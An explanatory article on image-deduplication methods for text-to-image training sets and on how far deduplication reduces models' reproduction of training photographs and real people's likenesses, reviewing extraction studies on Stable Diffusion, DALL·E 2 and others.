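# Does removing near-duplicate images stop image generators from reproducing real people?

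## Why are repeated images removed from training sets, and what has that to do with real people?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen are early and much-studied examples. Developers train such models on hundreds of millions or even billions of captioned pictures, most of them from the web, where many pictures appear more than once. An actor's press portrait, for example, may appear on thousands of pages. Copies with small differences, such as in compression, size or cropping, are called near-duplicates. Deduplication means finding groups of identical or near-duplicate images in a training set and keeping one, or a few, from each group.

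Developers remove repeated images mainly because a model trained many times on one picture may reproduce it almost unchanged. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images verbatim. OpenAI wanted original images by default, and it worried about copyright, ownership and, where the training data contained people's photographs, privacy. When its staff generated images for 50,000 captions from the training set, they found a few hundred true copies. All of the copied images had many near-duplicates in the training data, but almost all were simple vector graphics, so the finding provides little evidence about photographs of people.

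### How the models learn, and from what

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which is at bottom a network for removing noise. In one step of training, the training program takes a picture x from the collection, draws a random noise pattern ε of the same size, and mixes the two:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The time step t sets the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture x′, from a clean picture at one end to almost pure noise at the other. The network receives x′, t and the picture's caption, and predicts the noise that was added. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. The program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process many times with other pictures.

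To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, which the network removes over a series of steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. A random seed determines the starting noise, so different seeds normally give different pictures for the same prompt. *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the research group that released the model, states that Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, an eighth as high and as wide. It processes the text with CLIP, a pair of networks from OpenAI that turn texts and images into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together when the inputs are similar).

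The pictures and captions came from LAION-2B, the English part of an open collection described in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). The group built the collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for images with alt-text, the short description that a web page can carry for screen readers and search engines, and used that text as the caption. They then computed CLIP embeddings of each image and its caption, and dropped English pairs whose similarity fell below 0.28. Across all languages, this filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text. The group published a list of links and captions with some measurements attached, and recommended the collection, in that form, for academic research only.

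No one looked through the images in LAION-2B one by one, and the dataset included many repeats. The pipeline discarded some redundant images, but Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) later estimated in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that about 700 million of the images, roughly a third, were duplicates. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on LAION-2B and then on subsets of it, without further deduplication. CompVis acknowledges that this resulted in "some degree of memorization" of duplicated images.

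### What a hundred copies do to training

The effect of a repeat follows from the way training adds things up. Write ℓ(xᵢ) for the loss on picture i, averaged over noise patterns and time steps. Training tries to minimise the average over all N files in the collection:

L = (1/N) · [ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(x_N)]

If k of those files are the same picture x with the same caption, their terms are equal and collect into one:

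L = (k/N) · ℓ(x) + (1/N) · [the losses on all other files]

In a training set of N pictures, a picture that appears k times contributes to the training loss with weight k/N, which is k times the weight of a picture that appears once. This is only approximate for near-duplicates, because the files differ a little and their captions may differ a lot. OpenAI used the same equivalence for a different purpose, to correct an imbalance in its data, since doubling the loss on a picture emulates showing it twice.

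*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of Stable Diffusion's training set as 160 million images. A picture with 100 copies makes up one part in 1.6 million of that set, a small share but 100 times that of a picture that occurs once. The last stage of training for version 1.4 of the model ran for 225,000 steps with 2,048 pictures in each, so it used pictures about 461 million times. That averages roughly three uses per file in this stage, and so close to 290 for the picture with 100 copies.

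Extra weight on a picture can lead a network to copy it, rather than just get slightly better at that kind of picture. A network that minimised L perfectly would reproduce only training pictures, because the best possible guess about the noise in x′ depends only on which training pictures could have produced x′. Real networks stop well short of that because they have limited capacity and training time, and they learn what many pictures have in common before they learn the details of any single one. But when a picture appears 100 times in the training set, learning its details helps 100 times as often, so the network tends to learn them sooner.

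When a model begins to copy depends on the size of its training set as well as on how often it has processed each picture. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), a theoretical and experimental study of the delay before copying begins, compares models trained on sets of different sizes at a point where each model has processed every picture equally often. The models with larger training sets still begin to copy later. That fits the k/N argument, in which a picture competes with all the others for the network's parameters, although the experiment varied N and not k.

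Direct evidence that repeating training images can cause copying comes from small models. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny images, after repeating 64 of them between 2 and 800 times. Of 50,000 images that the network then generated, 16,605 were copies of one of those 64. In a similar experiment, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that a model memorised the duplicated part of its training data but still produced new images based on the rest.

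However, two copies of an image make up about one in 25,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, while 100 copies make up only about one in 1.6 million of Stable Diffusion's. CIFAR-10 models of this sort also work without captions. In a text-to-image model, if nearly every training image with a certain caption shows the same portrait, the model has learned little else to produce when someone types those words. This is probably why such a small share can be enough for it to reproduce the portrait.

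### The extraction experiment

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show at scale that Stable Diffusion reproduces photographs of real people from its training set. Their procedure needed the training captions but not the training pictures. It ran the model on the same caption with 500 random seeds, which should give 500 different images if the model is generating something new. If many of the images are nearly identical, the model is probably reproducing a memorized picture.

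The researchers first computed a CLIP embedding for each of the 160 million images, because comparing every pair pixel by pixel would have taken far too long. They counted images with very similar embeddings as near-duplicates. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total. In each batch of 500, they looked for at least ten pictures that were all nearly identical to one another. Plain pixel distance can produce false matches, since two unrelated pictures with the same grey background can score as close. They therefore cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged each pair by its worst-matching tile.

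The researchers used the original images only at this stage, to check the suspected copies. They measured the root-mean-square difference between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, where resaving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. With a limit of 0.15, they found 94 copies, and inspecting the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye added 13 more, for a total of 107. The often-quoted figure of 109 comes from the preprint of the same study, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), but the components given there also add up to 107.

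The total of 107 copies is small, at about one caption in 3,300, even though the captions were chosen because copying was likely. It is a lower bound on what the model could be made to return, since the researchers expected a distance measure closer to human perception to find more. The result matters for real people because the main subject was a recognisable person in 58% of the copies, or about 62 of them. Products for sale made up 17% and logos or posters 14%.

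Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. Carlini and colleagues searched almost exclusively among heavily duplicated pictures, as they acknowledge, so their experiment can't establish a number of duplicates below which a photograph is safe. In the same paper, they also extracted three pictures from Imagen that had no duplicates, and found that a CIFAR-10 model retrained on deduplicated data copied less but did not stop copying.

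A large number of copies is also not enough to make a generator reproduce an image. Webster and colleagues selected one hundred of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B and generated nine pictures from the caption of each. Some of the results were verbatim copies. Given the German caption of a news photograph of Sylvester Stallone, about Rambo and Rocky sequels, Stable Diffusion produced that photograph regardless of the seed. Other heavily duplicated images were reproduced only loosely or not at all. Webster and colleagues concluded that the number of duplicates is one factor among several, and guessed that the variety and distinctiveness of the captions also matter.

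Prompts that made the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce training images are much less effective on a successor, Stable Diffusion 3. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tested 500 of them on the newer model and compared the output with training images using SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), an image embedding trained to recognise edited copies of the same picture. Only 39 prompts produced an image above the paper's similarity cut-off of 0.3. But earlier researchers had collected those prompts by attacking earlier models, so the result shows that the newer model has mostly lost the old copies. It doesn't show which pictures from its own training data the newer model might reproduce.

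### A copied photograph and a recognisable face

The best-known picture from the extraction study is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. The training set contained her Wikipedia photograph with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". When Carlini and colleagues typed only her name, Stable Diffusion returned the same photograph. Its distance from the original was 0.031, not much more than JPEG compression would have caused.

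That output closely copied a particular training photograph, which is photo reproduction, and showed a recognisable likeness of a real person, which is identity reproduction. The two coincide here because the photograph is a portrait. If the model had shown Lotz in a different dress, at a desk, from an angle nobody had photographed, and her friends had still recognised her, that would have been identity reproduction alone. A copied shoe advertisement with no person in it is only photo reproduction.

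Carlini and colleagues describe a case in which Stable Diffusion produced a likeness without copying a photograph. Asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, it generated a clearly recognisable image of him, yet the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. By their definition the image was not memorised, so it is not among the 107. They deliberately left out such cases because their definition concerns photographs, but they add that a model's ability to make new, recognisable pictures of particular people could still harm those people's privacy. Their count therefore doesn't show how many people Stable Diffusion can depict.

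*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the person, using the term identity memorisation for a model's reproduction of a real individual's likeness when given their name. It contrasts this with identity fabrication, in which the model has not learned whom the name refers to and generates a plausible face based on the sex or ethnic background the name suggests. A realistic face is therefore not enough to show identity memorisation. Showing that requires comparing the face with the person's own, because even a thorough comparison with training photographs tests only whether the model copied a photograph.

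Deduplication removes extra copies of a photograph but keeps different photographs of the same person. Suppose a training set holds 100 copies of one portrait of a woman and 40 different photographs of her. Keeping one file from each group of duplicates leaves 41 of the 140 files. If we ignore the change in the training set's total size, the portrait's weight drops by a factor of 100, while the weight of all pictures of her together drops by a factor of about 3.4. For a film star with thousands of distinct photographs, the combined weight may barely change. For someone whose only picture online is a widely copied portrait, both weights drop by the same factor.

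These facts describe the data and do not settle what a trained model can do. Removing near-duplicates can reasonably be expected to make photo reproduction rarer, but it is unclear by how much and for which pictures. A fall in the number of copied photographs would not show whether identity reproduction, in which a model puts a real person's recognisable face into a new picture, also becomes rarer.

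## How are near-duplicates found among billions of images?

A deduplication program needs a test for whether two files show the same picture. A strict test takes little computation and rarely matches different pictures, but it misses copies that someone has altered. A looser test catches more of those copies but also wrongly matches more pictures that are different. Many developers run several tests in a row, starting with the one that takes the least computation.

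### Addresses and files

The strictest test compares web addresses. If two entries in a list of links have the same URL, the program drops one without opening the image. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023), a study of redundancy in LAION, notes that LAION's makers had already applied a simple check of this kind. The check misses copies of the same image at different addresses, such as an actor's press portrait that each newspaper hosts on its own site.

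A file hash is a short string of fixed length, computed from a file's content by a standard function such as MD5 or SHA-256. Files of any length can be hashed. Identical files always get identical strings, so a program can find exact copies by sorting the strings instead of comparing every pair of files. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026), an open collection of about 100 million images, used SHA-256 as a final check that no identical files remained.

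But changing a single byte produces a completely different string. When a newspaper's website resizes the portrait or saves it at a lower quality, nearly all the bytes change, although a reader would see no difference. Perham (2010) ran into this problem when he had to keep repeated pictures out of automatically generated galleries, and concluded in *Detecting Duplicate Images with Phashion* that the fingerprint had to come from what the image shows, not from its exact bytes.

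### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of that kind: a short bit string computed from an image's coarse appearance, so that similar pictures get similar strings. The most common version is pHash. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, which documents an open training set of 103.8 million images, describe its steps:

1. Convert the image to shades of grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels. This discards colour and fine detail.
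2. Apply a discrete cosine transform. It replaces the 1,024 grey values with 1,024 coefficients, each of which measures how strongly the picture matches one wave pattern, from very broad waves to very fine ones.
3. Keep only the 8 × 8 block of coefficients for the broadest patterns.
4. Find the median of these 64 numbers. Write 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for each of the others, which gives 64 bits.
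5. To compare two images, count the positions at which their bits differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

A smaller version shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the shrunken picture has only 4 × 4 grey values, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and is light at the top and dark at the bottom:

```
200  180  160  140
180  160  120  100
100   80   60   40
 60   50   30   20
```

For a picture of this size, each coefficient is

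C(u,v) = Σ p(r,c) · cos(π(2r+1)u/8) · cos(π(2c+1)v/8)

where p(r,c) is the grey value in row r and column c, counting from 0, and the sum runs over all 16 pixels. The numbers u and v set how quickly the wave changes down and across the picture. With u and v limited to 0 and 1, there are four coefficients. C(0,0) is 1,680, the sum of all the grey values. C(0,1) is 260, because the left side is somewhat lighter than the right, and C(1,0) is 588, because the top is much lighter than the bottom. C(1,1) is only 27. The median lies halfway between 260 and 588, at 424, so the four bits are 1010.

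A resaved copy in which every grey value is off by up to three might give 1681, 260, 586 and 27. Its bits would still be 1010, so its Hamming distance from the original would be 0. A picture that darkened mainly from left to right would give 1100, a distance of 2.

Developers disagree about how many of the 64 bits may differ before two pictures count as distinct. *Design & Validation*, a web page where the makers of the pHash hashing library report their tests, suggests a cut-off of 22. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a much stricter search of two large image collections, including an earlier, smaller LAION set, which counted two images as duplicates only if at most two bits differed. Even that may be too loose for some pictures. Aubin and colleagues found unrelated images just one bit apart, including a shoe and a memory card, each in the centre of a white background. The hash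 records little more than the layout of light and dark, which is the same in those two pictures. Cropping or mirroring a picture changes that layout, so the hash can fail to match the altered copy with the original.

### Embeddings

Looser searches compare the lists of numbers in two images' embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b is

cos(a,b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d) / (|a| · |b|)

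where d is how many numbers each list has and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, around 0 when they have nothing in common, and at lowest −1. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

A high similarity means different things depending on how the network was trained. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images to place each image close to its own caption and far from the captions of other images. Two different photographs can therefore end up close together if similar words would describe them, such as two portraits of one actor at the same film premiere. SSCD, the embedding trained to recognise edited copies, should place those portraits further apart. That makes SSCD the more natural choice for deduplication, but web-scraped collections often come with CLIP embeddings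 because their makers used them to filter the captions.

When building MONET, Aubin and colleagues first used URL matching and pHash to remove about 21.6 million images. They then used SSCD to remove another 5.22 million, including crops, mirrored copies and images with added watermarks.

*Institutional Books* (2026) directly compares hashing and embeddings, although on illustrations and other elements cut from digitised books rather than web photographs. Of the same 43.7 million image files, perceptual hashing alone would have removed 22.2% and an embedding search alone 31.0%. The developers removed only the files that both methods flagged, which were 19.6% of the total. Some of the embedding search's extra matches were clearly not copies. Its two largest groups held 824,599 decorative items and 418,436 barcodes, and barcodes are designed to differ from one another.

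### Two quintillion pairs

A collection of n images contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two billion images form about 2 × 10¹⁸ pairs. A computer that compared a billion pairs every second would need 63 years to check them all. A test that wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion would still produce two million false matches. This is probably one reason why a cut-off that looks safe on a small test set can do badly on a web-sized one.

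The usual way to avoid comparing every pair of images is to sort them into clusters first and search for duplicates only within each cluster. The k-means method starts with k points in the space of embeddings, assigns every image to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its images, and repeats the last two steps. Near-duplicates have nearly the same embedding, so they usually land in the same cluster. With k clusters of equal size, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about k.

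The method misses duplicate pairs whose images fall in different clusters. When OpenAI tested it on a small part of DALL·E 2's training data, a single division into 1,024 clusters found 85% of the duplicate pairs. Clustering a different random sample of the data puts the boundaries in different places, so a pair split by one clustering may share a cluster in another. OpenAI therefore used five clusterings and searched for copies of each image in all five of the clusters that contained it. This found 97% of the duplicate pairs on a subset of the data.

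If each clustering had missed its 15% independently, five would have found more than 99.9% of the duplicate pairs. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some pairs are hard to keep in the same cluster wherever the boundaries fall, perhaps because one image has been altered more heavily. When OpenAI applied the procedure to the whole training set of several hundred million images, it removed almost a quarter of them.

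To find near-duplicates with their method, SemDeDup, Abbas and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to divide 440 million images from LAION-2B into 50,000 clusters, then computed the cosine similarity of every pair within each cluster. This took about 110 GPU hours, less than 1% of the GPU time needed to train a CLIP model on the same images.

Even storing the embeddings for all of LAION-2B is difficult. Webster and colleagues used two kinds, and the larger has 1,024 numbers per image, which takes more than four terabytes at two bytes per number. They therefore trained a small network to reduce each embedding to 128 numbers while keeping neighbouring images close together. They then applied product quantisation, which cuts the shortened embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a table of 256 standard pieces. The most compact version used four pieces,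 so each image took four bytes and the whole collection took less than ten gigabytes. They also divided the images by similarity into 65,536 groups of about 35,000 each, and the program searched only the few groups nearest to the image being checked. The work took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Compression on this scale distorts distances. If d(x,y) is the distance from image x to the compressed version of image y, then even d(x,x), the distance from an image to its own compressed version, is not zero. A fixed cut-off worked badly for this reason. Webster and colleagues instead counted y as a duplicate of x if

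|d(x,x) − d(x,y)| / d(x,x) < 0.01

If images x and y are copies of the same picture, they compress to almost the same thing, so x should be about as far from the compressed y as from the compressed x.

Three versions of this search marked 625 million, 640 million and 682 million images as duplicates. The figure of roughly 700 million comes from the last version, in which an estimated 91% of the marked images really were duplicates. That implies some 60 million false matches. Webster and colleagues made the estimate by checking a sample against the uncompressed CLIP embeddings with a strict threshold, so it accounts for errors caused by compression but not for errors in CLIP itself. They also expected to miss some duplicates because they put speed ahead of finding every one, so the figure of 700 million is best treated as approximate.

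### From pairs to groups

A search for matches produces a list of pairs, which a developer has to turn into groups before deleting anything. The standard procedure, called union-find, starts with every image in its own group and merges two groups whenever an image in one matches an image in the other. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C do not match each other.

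Such chains help with heavily copied pictures. Aubin and colleagues retrieved only the 64 nearest neighbours of each image, but thousands of copies of a picture can still form one group if overlapping neighbourhoods connect them. Chains can also join pictures that are quite different. In a rapid series of portraits, each frame may match the next while the person turns from facing the camera to looking away, and the program would then keep only one frame from the series.

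The program must also choose which image in each group to keep. Aubin and colleagues kept the one with the best resolution and aesthetic score, while the search in *Back into Plato's Cave* kept whichever came first. Abbas and colleagues kept the image least similar to the centre of its cluster. They also tried keeping a random image or the most typical one, and the CLIP models trained on the results were about equally accurate. *VL-Dedup* (2026) mentions FairDeDup, a variant of SemDeDup that chooses which images to keep so that the data stays balanced across sensitive concepts. The chosen image also keeps its own caption, so if copies of a portrait had different captions, the choice may determine whether the person's name stays attached to it.

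### Where to set the threshold

Raising the similarity threshold deletes fewer pictures that are not copies but leaves more altered copies in the data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a search for duplicates among scanned documents that was tuned to avoid false matches. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 82.9%, meaning it missed about one in six real duplicate pairs.

OpenAI had the opposite problem with DALL·E 2's data, where many of the near-duplicates its search found differed in ways that mattered. For example, some drawings showed the same clock at one o'clock, two o'clock and three o'clock. A model trained on all of them is likely to memorise that clock, but it may also learn how clocks show the time. OpenAI worried that deleting so many images would make the model worse, so it trained two otherwise identical models, one on the full data and one on the deduplicated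 data. People who compared their images slightly preferred those from the model trained on deduplicated data. This suggests that deduplication didn't reduce overall quality, but because the preference was an average, the model could still have become worse at something narrow, such as drawing clocks.

SemDeDup shows how much depends on the threshold. For the 440 million LAION images, Abbas and colleagues report the following:

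| Lowest cosine similarity that counts as a match | Share of images removed |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 20% |
| 0.97 | 28% |
| 0.93 | 37% |
| 0.876 | 50% |
| 0.74 | 80% |

At the top of the table, the matches look identical to the human eye. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union's flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found". Slightly lower thresholds add versions of one picture with different margins, crops or colours. Further down, more of the matches are separate photographs of similar things. Abbas and colleagues chose their thresholds to reach a desired dataset size, to make training cheaper. Removing 37% of the images did not reduce accuracy, but they measured this on CLIP models, which classify pictures and do not generate them. A dataset filtered with SemDeDup may therefore have lost many pictures that were not copies, or it may still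 contain altered copies, depending on the size its developer wanted.

Two groups of developers using the same embedding, SSCD, reached different conclusions in 2026 about how similar two images must score to count as near-duplicates. Aubin and colleagues used the threshold SSCD's makers recommend, 0.75, and checked it by looking at pairs. Above it they saw near-duplicates, apart from some designs built on a shared template, and below it they saw related but distinct pictures. Chandrasegaran and colleagues looked at pairs from their own collection and found distinct images scoring well above 0.90, which differed in pose, viewpoint or composition. Some pairs between 0.95 and 0.9625 still looked different to them.

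This may be partly because GPIC comes mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where people upload several shots taken within seconds of each other. Its developers also had reason to be cautious about removing images, since they accepted only those with permissive licences, which are hard to replace. They first tried thresholds from 0.75 to 0.95 on samples of 108,000 to 3.4 million images and used the results to predict how many images the full search would remove. Applying the percentage removed from a sample to the full collection would have given a much too low estimate, because a random 1% of a collection contains only about 0.01% of its pairs.

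The final procedure used two rules. The first removed the lower-resolution image from any pair with a similarity above 0.9625. The second linked all pairs above 0.90 into groups and kept only one image from each group of at least five. Of about 110 million images, 101.3 million remained.

Two portraits of a woman from one photo session, with her head at different angles, would probably both stay under the stricter of the two GPIC rules, but one might be removed under a threshold of 0.75. Besides removing copies of the same photograph, a loose threshold can therefore reduce the number of different photographs from which a model can learn her face, much more than a strict threshold does.

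### What developers disclose

Chandrasegaran and colleagues observe that the makers of leading image and video generators rarely publish details of their training. The reports that cover deduplication mostly describe the same sequence of methods, but in less detail than OpenAI gave for DALL·E 2.

Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes filtering a pool of more than 10 billion images. The developers first removed files with identical MD5 values, along with small, broken and badly exposed images. A second stage removed watermarked pictures, collages and AI-generated images, among others. The developers then grouped the remaining images by embedding and removed further duplicates, which made up only about 0.5% of the data. The original pool may have had a larger share of near-duplicates, because the earlier filters had already discarded more than half of it. The report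 does not specify the embedding or how similar two images had to be to count as duplicates.

*HiDream-I1* (2025), from the company HiDream.ai, describes a search within clusters that removed about 20% of the images collected. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), on a later model, gives the same share and explains the method. The developers computed SSCD embeddings, used a sample of two million images to set up 16,000 clusters, and kept one image from each set of near-duplicates within a cluster. They do not state the similarity threshold or estimate how many duplicates they missed. They also describe only one clustering. A single clustering missed 15% of duplicate pairs in OpenAI's test, but that test used far fewer clusters and OpenAI's own data, so the share HiDream.ai missed may be quite different.

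Other reports add further levels of deduplication. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes separate passes for exact copies, near-duplicates and images with similar content, the last of which uses embeddings from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image-editing model trained on pairs of images from before and after a change. The model's developers searched for repeats among single images and then among these pairs. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes experiments that still use LAION's data, in a deduplicated version with new captions of ReLAION, the edition that LAION released after a safety review.

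Some developers deliberately collect different photographs of the same person, and searches like these would leave most of them in place. HiDream-O1-Image's developers gathered sets of pictures showing one person in different poses, lighting and scenes, so that the model could learn to put a person from a reference picture into a new setting.

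## How much does deduplication reduce the copying of photographs?

The clearest way to measure the effect of deduplication is to train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on the deduplicated data, and count the training pictures that each version reproduces. This is expensive for large models, so most of the evidence comes from small models, developers' tests of their own unreleased models, or successive versions of Stable Diffusion that also differ in other ways. In all of these comparisons, models trained on deduplicated data copied less, but the reduction ranged from about a quarter to nearly all of the copying. The comparisons measured only the copying of photographs and did not test whether the models could still reproduce a person's likeness.

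### Retraining on small images

Carlini and colleagues tested deduplication on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny images. They used a program called imagededup to find images with a similarity above 0.85, and removed 5,275 of them, about a tenth of the set. They then trained a diffusion model on the rest, generated about a million images, and counted how many different training images it had reproduced. The model reproduced 986, down 23% from 1,280 before deduplication.

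A generated image counted as a copy only if it was unusually close to one training image, compared with its average distance from the 50 nearest training images. A fixed distance limit had mostly flagged blue skies and green landscapes, which are close to many training images.

The two counts may not be fully comparable. The 1,280 copies came from 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, but Carlini and colleagues mention only one model trained on the deduplicated images. If they compared 16 models with one, some of the difference could come from the number of models or the size of their training sets.

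Carlini and colleagues did not consider the drop substantial, but they expected deduplication to work much better on larger collections. In Stable Diffusion, they had found a much stronger link between how often a picture was duplicated and whether they could extract it. The amount of training per picture may explain the difference. A public CIFAR-10 model from OpenAI trained for 500,000 steps of 128 images, so it used every image nearly 1,300 times. The last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.4 used each file only about three times. A model may therefore memorise a CIFAR-10 image that has no duplicates, because that image can get as much training as a picture with more than 400 copies got in that stage.

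*From Modes to Memories* attributes more of the copying to duplicates, even on CIFAR-10. In up to 300,000 images generated by OpenAI's public model, copies of training images were no more common than apparent copies of images outside the training set. The few training images the model reproduced belonged to groups of near-duplicates. The two studies used different rules for what counts as a copy, which may be why one found hundreds of copies and the other almost none.

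The public model also served as the comparison for the experiment in which 64 images appeared up to 800 times. A third of the images generated by the model trained with these planted duplicates were copies, while the public model produced none. However, the planted files made up a fifth of the training set, far more than any one group of duplicates would in a web collection. The model trained with duplicates was also 1% to 4.5% worse at predicting the noise in images that neither model had trained on, so the two were not perfectly matched.

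Another experiment in the same study suggests that a developer need not find every duplicate to stop a model from generating a picture. The researchers added new pictures to a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, including each one between once and 32 times, and generated 100,000 images from each trained model. The models almost never reproduced pictures with up to four copies, occasionally reproduced those with eight, and reproduced every picture with at least 16. The training set was very small, so these numbers can't be carried over to LAION-2B, but a search that misses a few duplicates may still be useful.

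Counting copies in the output can miss pictures that the network has memorised but tends not to generate. To look for such pictures, the researchers ran a single denoising step on each clean picture, as if it contained noise, and varied the assumed amount of noise. A memorised picture tends to stay nearly the same up to a higher assumed amount than other pictures do. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test flagged between 22% and 88% of the added pictures that had never appeared in the output, depending on how unusual the pictures were.

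### Retraining text-to-image models

OpenAI generated images from 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred copies of training images. It then deduplicated DALL·E 2's training data, trained a new model and repeated the search with the same captions. The new model never reproduced the training image that belonged to the caption. OpenAI also compared each of the 50,000 new images with the entire training set, in case the model had copied a different picture, and found no copies.

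If the captions were a random sample, finding no copies in 50,000 attempts would mean that the true rate was probably below one in 17,000, down from about one in 200 before deduplication. But almost all of the original copies were simple vector graphics, so the test included few copied photographs that could have disappeared. OpenAI also appears to have generated only one image per caption, whereas Carlini and colleagues generated 500, so OpenAI would usually have missed a photograph that the model reproduced once in every hundred attempts.

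OpenAI doesn't say whether the few hundred copies came from the same full-data model it used to compare image quality. They may have come from an earlier model that also differed in other ways. Outside researchers can't repeat the test because OpenAI hasn't released the models or the data.

The paper on Stable Diffusion 3, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), describes a test closer to the extraction experiment by Carlini and colleagues. The developers compared two models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They removed only exact duplicates from one model's training data, and for the other they also used SSCD to remove near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.5. They then searched for copies with the same method and the same numbers of captions and pictures as Carlini and colleagues. Counting groups of at least ten nearly identical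 pictures, they found a fifth as many potential copies after near-deduplication. Near-deduplication also reduced the number when they required larger or smaller groups.

This fivefold reduction probably understates the full effect of deduplication, because exact duplicates had already been removed from the comparison model's data. Exact duplicates can make up most of the duplicates in a dataset. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) reports that about 500 million images in LAION-2B have files identical to another image's. The earlier search of LAION-2B, which Webster also led, had found roughly 700 million duplicates in all.

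The figure is also uncertain. The developers describe the results as "potentially memorized" examples, and their procedure compares generated pictures only with each other, not with the training images, so some of the groups may not be copies. Deduplication also removes captions along with pictures. If the prompts came from the original data, the new model had never trained on many of them, and the test could have missed a photograph that the model would reproduce only when given its one remaining caption.

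The experiment's SSCD threshold of 0.5 is much looser than the 0.75 that Aubin and colleagues used for MONET, so it probably also removed many related but distinct pictures. The experiment doesn't show whether a stricter threshold, which would keep more of those pictures, would reduce copying as much.

### From Stable Diffusion 1 to Stable Diffusion 2

Outside researchers can compare Stable Diffusion 1, whose developers did not deduplicate its training data, with Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers did. Webster made this comparison using a faster way of finding copies. When a model has memorised the picture for a caption, it can often produce a clear version in one denoising step, whereas one step normally gives only a blur for other captions.

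Webster started with the captions of the two million most-duplicated images in LAION-2B. For each caption, Webster had Stable Diffusion 1 process pure noise once and measured how much the network changed it. Webster then took the 30,000 captions with the largest changes, generated four one-step pictures for each, and checked whether the same edges appeared in the same places. This took about 2,000 times less computation per caption than generating 500 full pictures.

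Webster then sorted the confirmed copies into three kinds. An exact copy closely matches the training image that has the prompt as its caption. A retrieved copy closely matches some other image in LAION-2B. A template copy matches a training image except in one region, such as a furniture advertisement in which only the colour of the carpet differs. Webster found the following numbers of each:

| Model | Deduplicated training data? | Exact copies | Template copies | Retrieved copies |
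|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| RealisticVision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

Between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, exact copies fell by 94%, from 71 to 4, while template copies fell by only a little over half. Template copies made up 21 of the 25 that remained, probably because an ordinary search for near-duplicates doesn't match images whose changing region differs enough. Webster's text is inconsistent about whether any exact copies remained, though the drop is large either way. The table lists four in Stable Diffusion 2, but one passage reports finding none. Another passage describes deduplication as effective against many of the earlier copies "but not all", which fits the table better.

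Webster's selection of captions favours the newer model. The 30,000 candidates for Stable Diffusion 2 appear to be the ones that stood out in Stable Diffusion 1, so the search could miss a photograph that only the newer model has memorised.

This problem is greater for DeepFloyd, an image generator from Stability AI's DeepFloyd lab, and for the commercial service Midjourney. Webster tested both with the prompts that had scored highest in the attack on Stable Diffusion 1, instead of running a separate search on each. Webster used 500 of these prompts on DeepFloyd. The number for Midjourney is also 500 according to the note to the table, but according to the text, about 100 were entered by hand through the chat service Discord. The low counts therefore don't show that these models copy less overall.

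Midjourney provides even less evidence about deduplication, because the company had not disclosed whether it deduplicated its data. Webster guessed that it had because the model returned few exact copies, so using Midjourney as evidence that deduplication reduces copying would be circular.

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are versions of Stable Diffusion 1 that other developers trained further on their own pictures. They still produced many of the same copies, and RealisticVision produced more exact copies than the original. Further training on new pictures does not reliably remove what a model has memorised, so a developer who wants the benefit of deduplication should do it before the main training.

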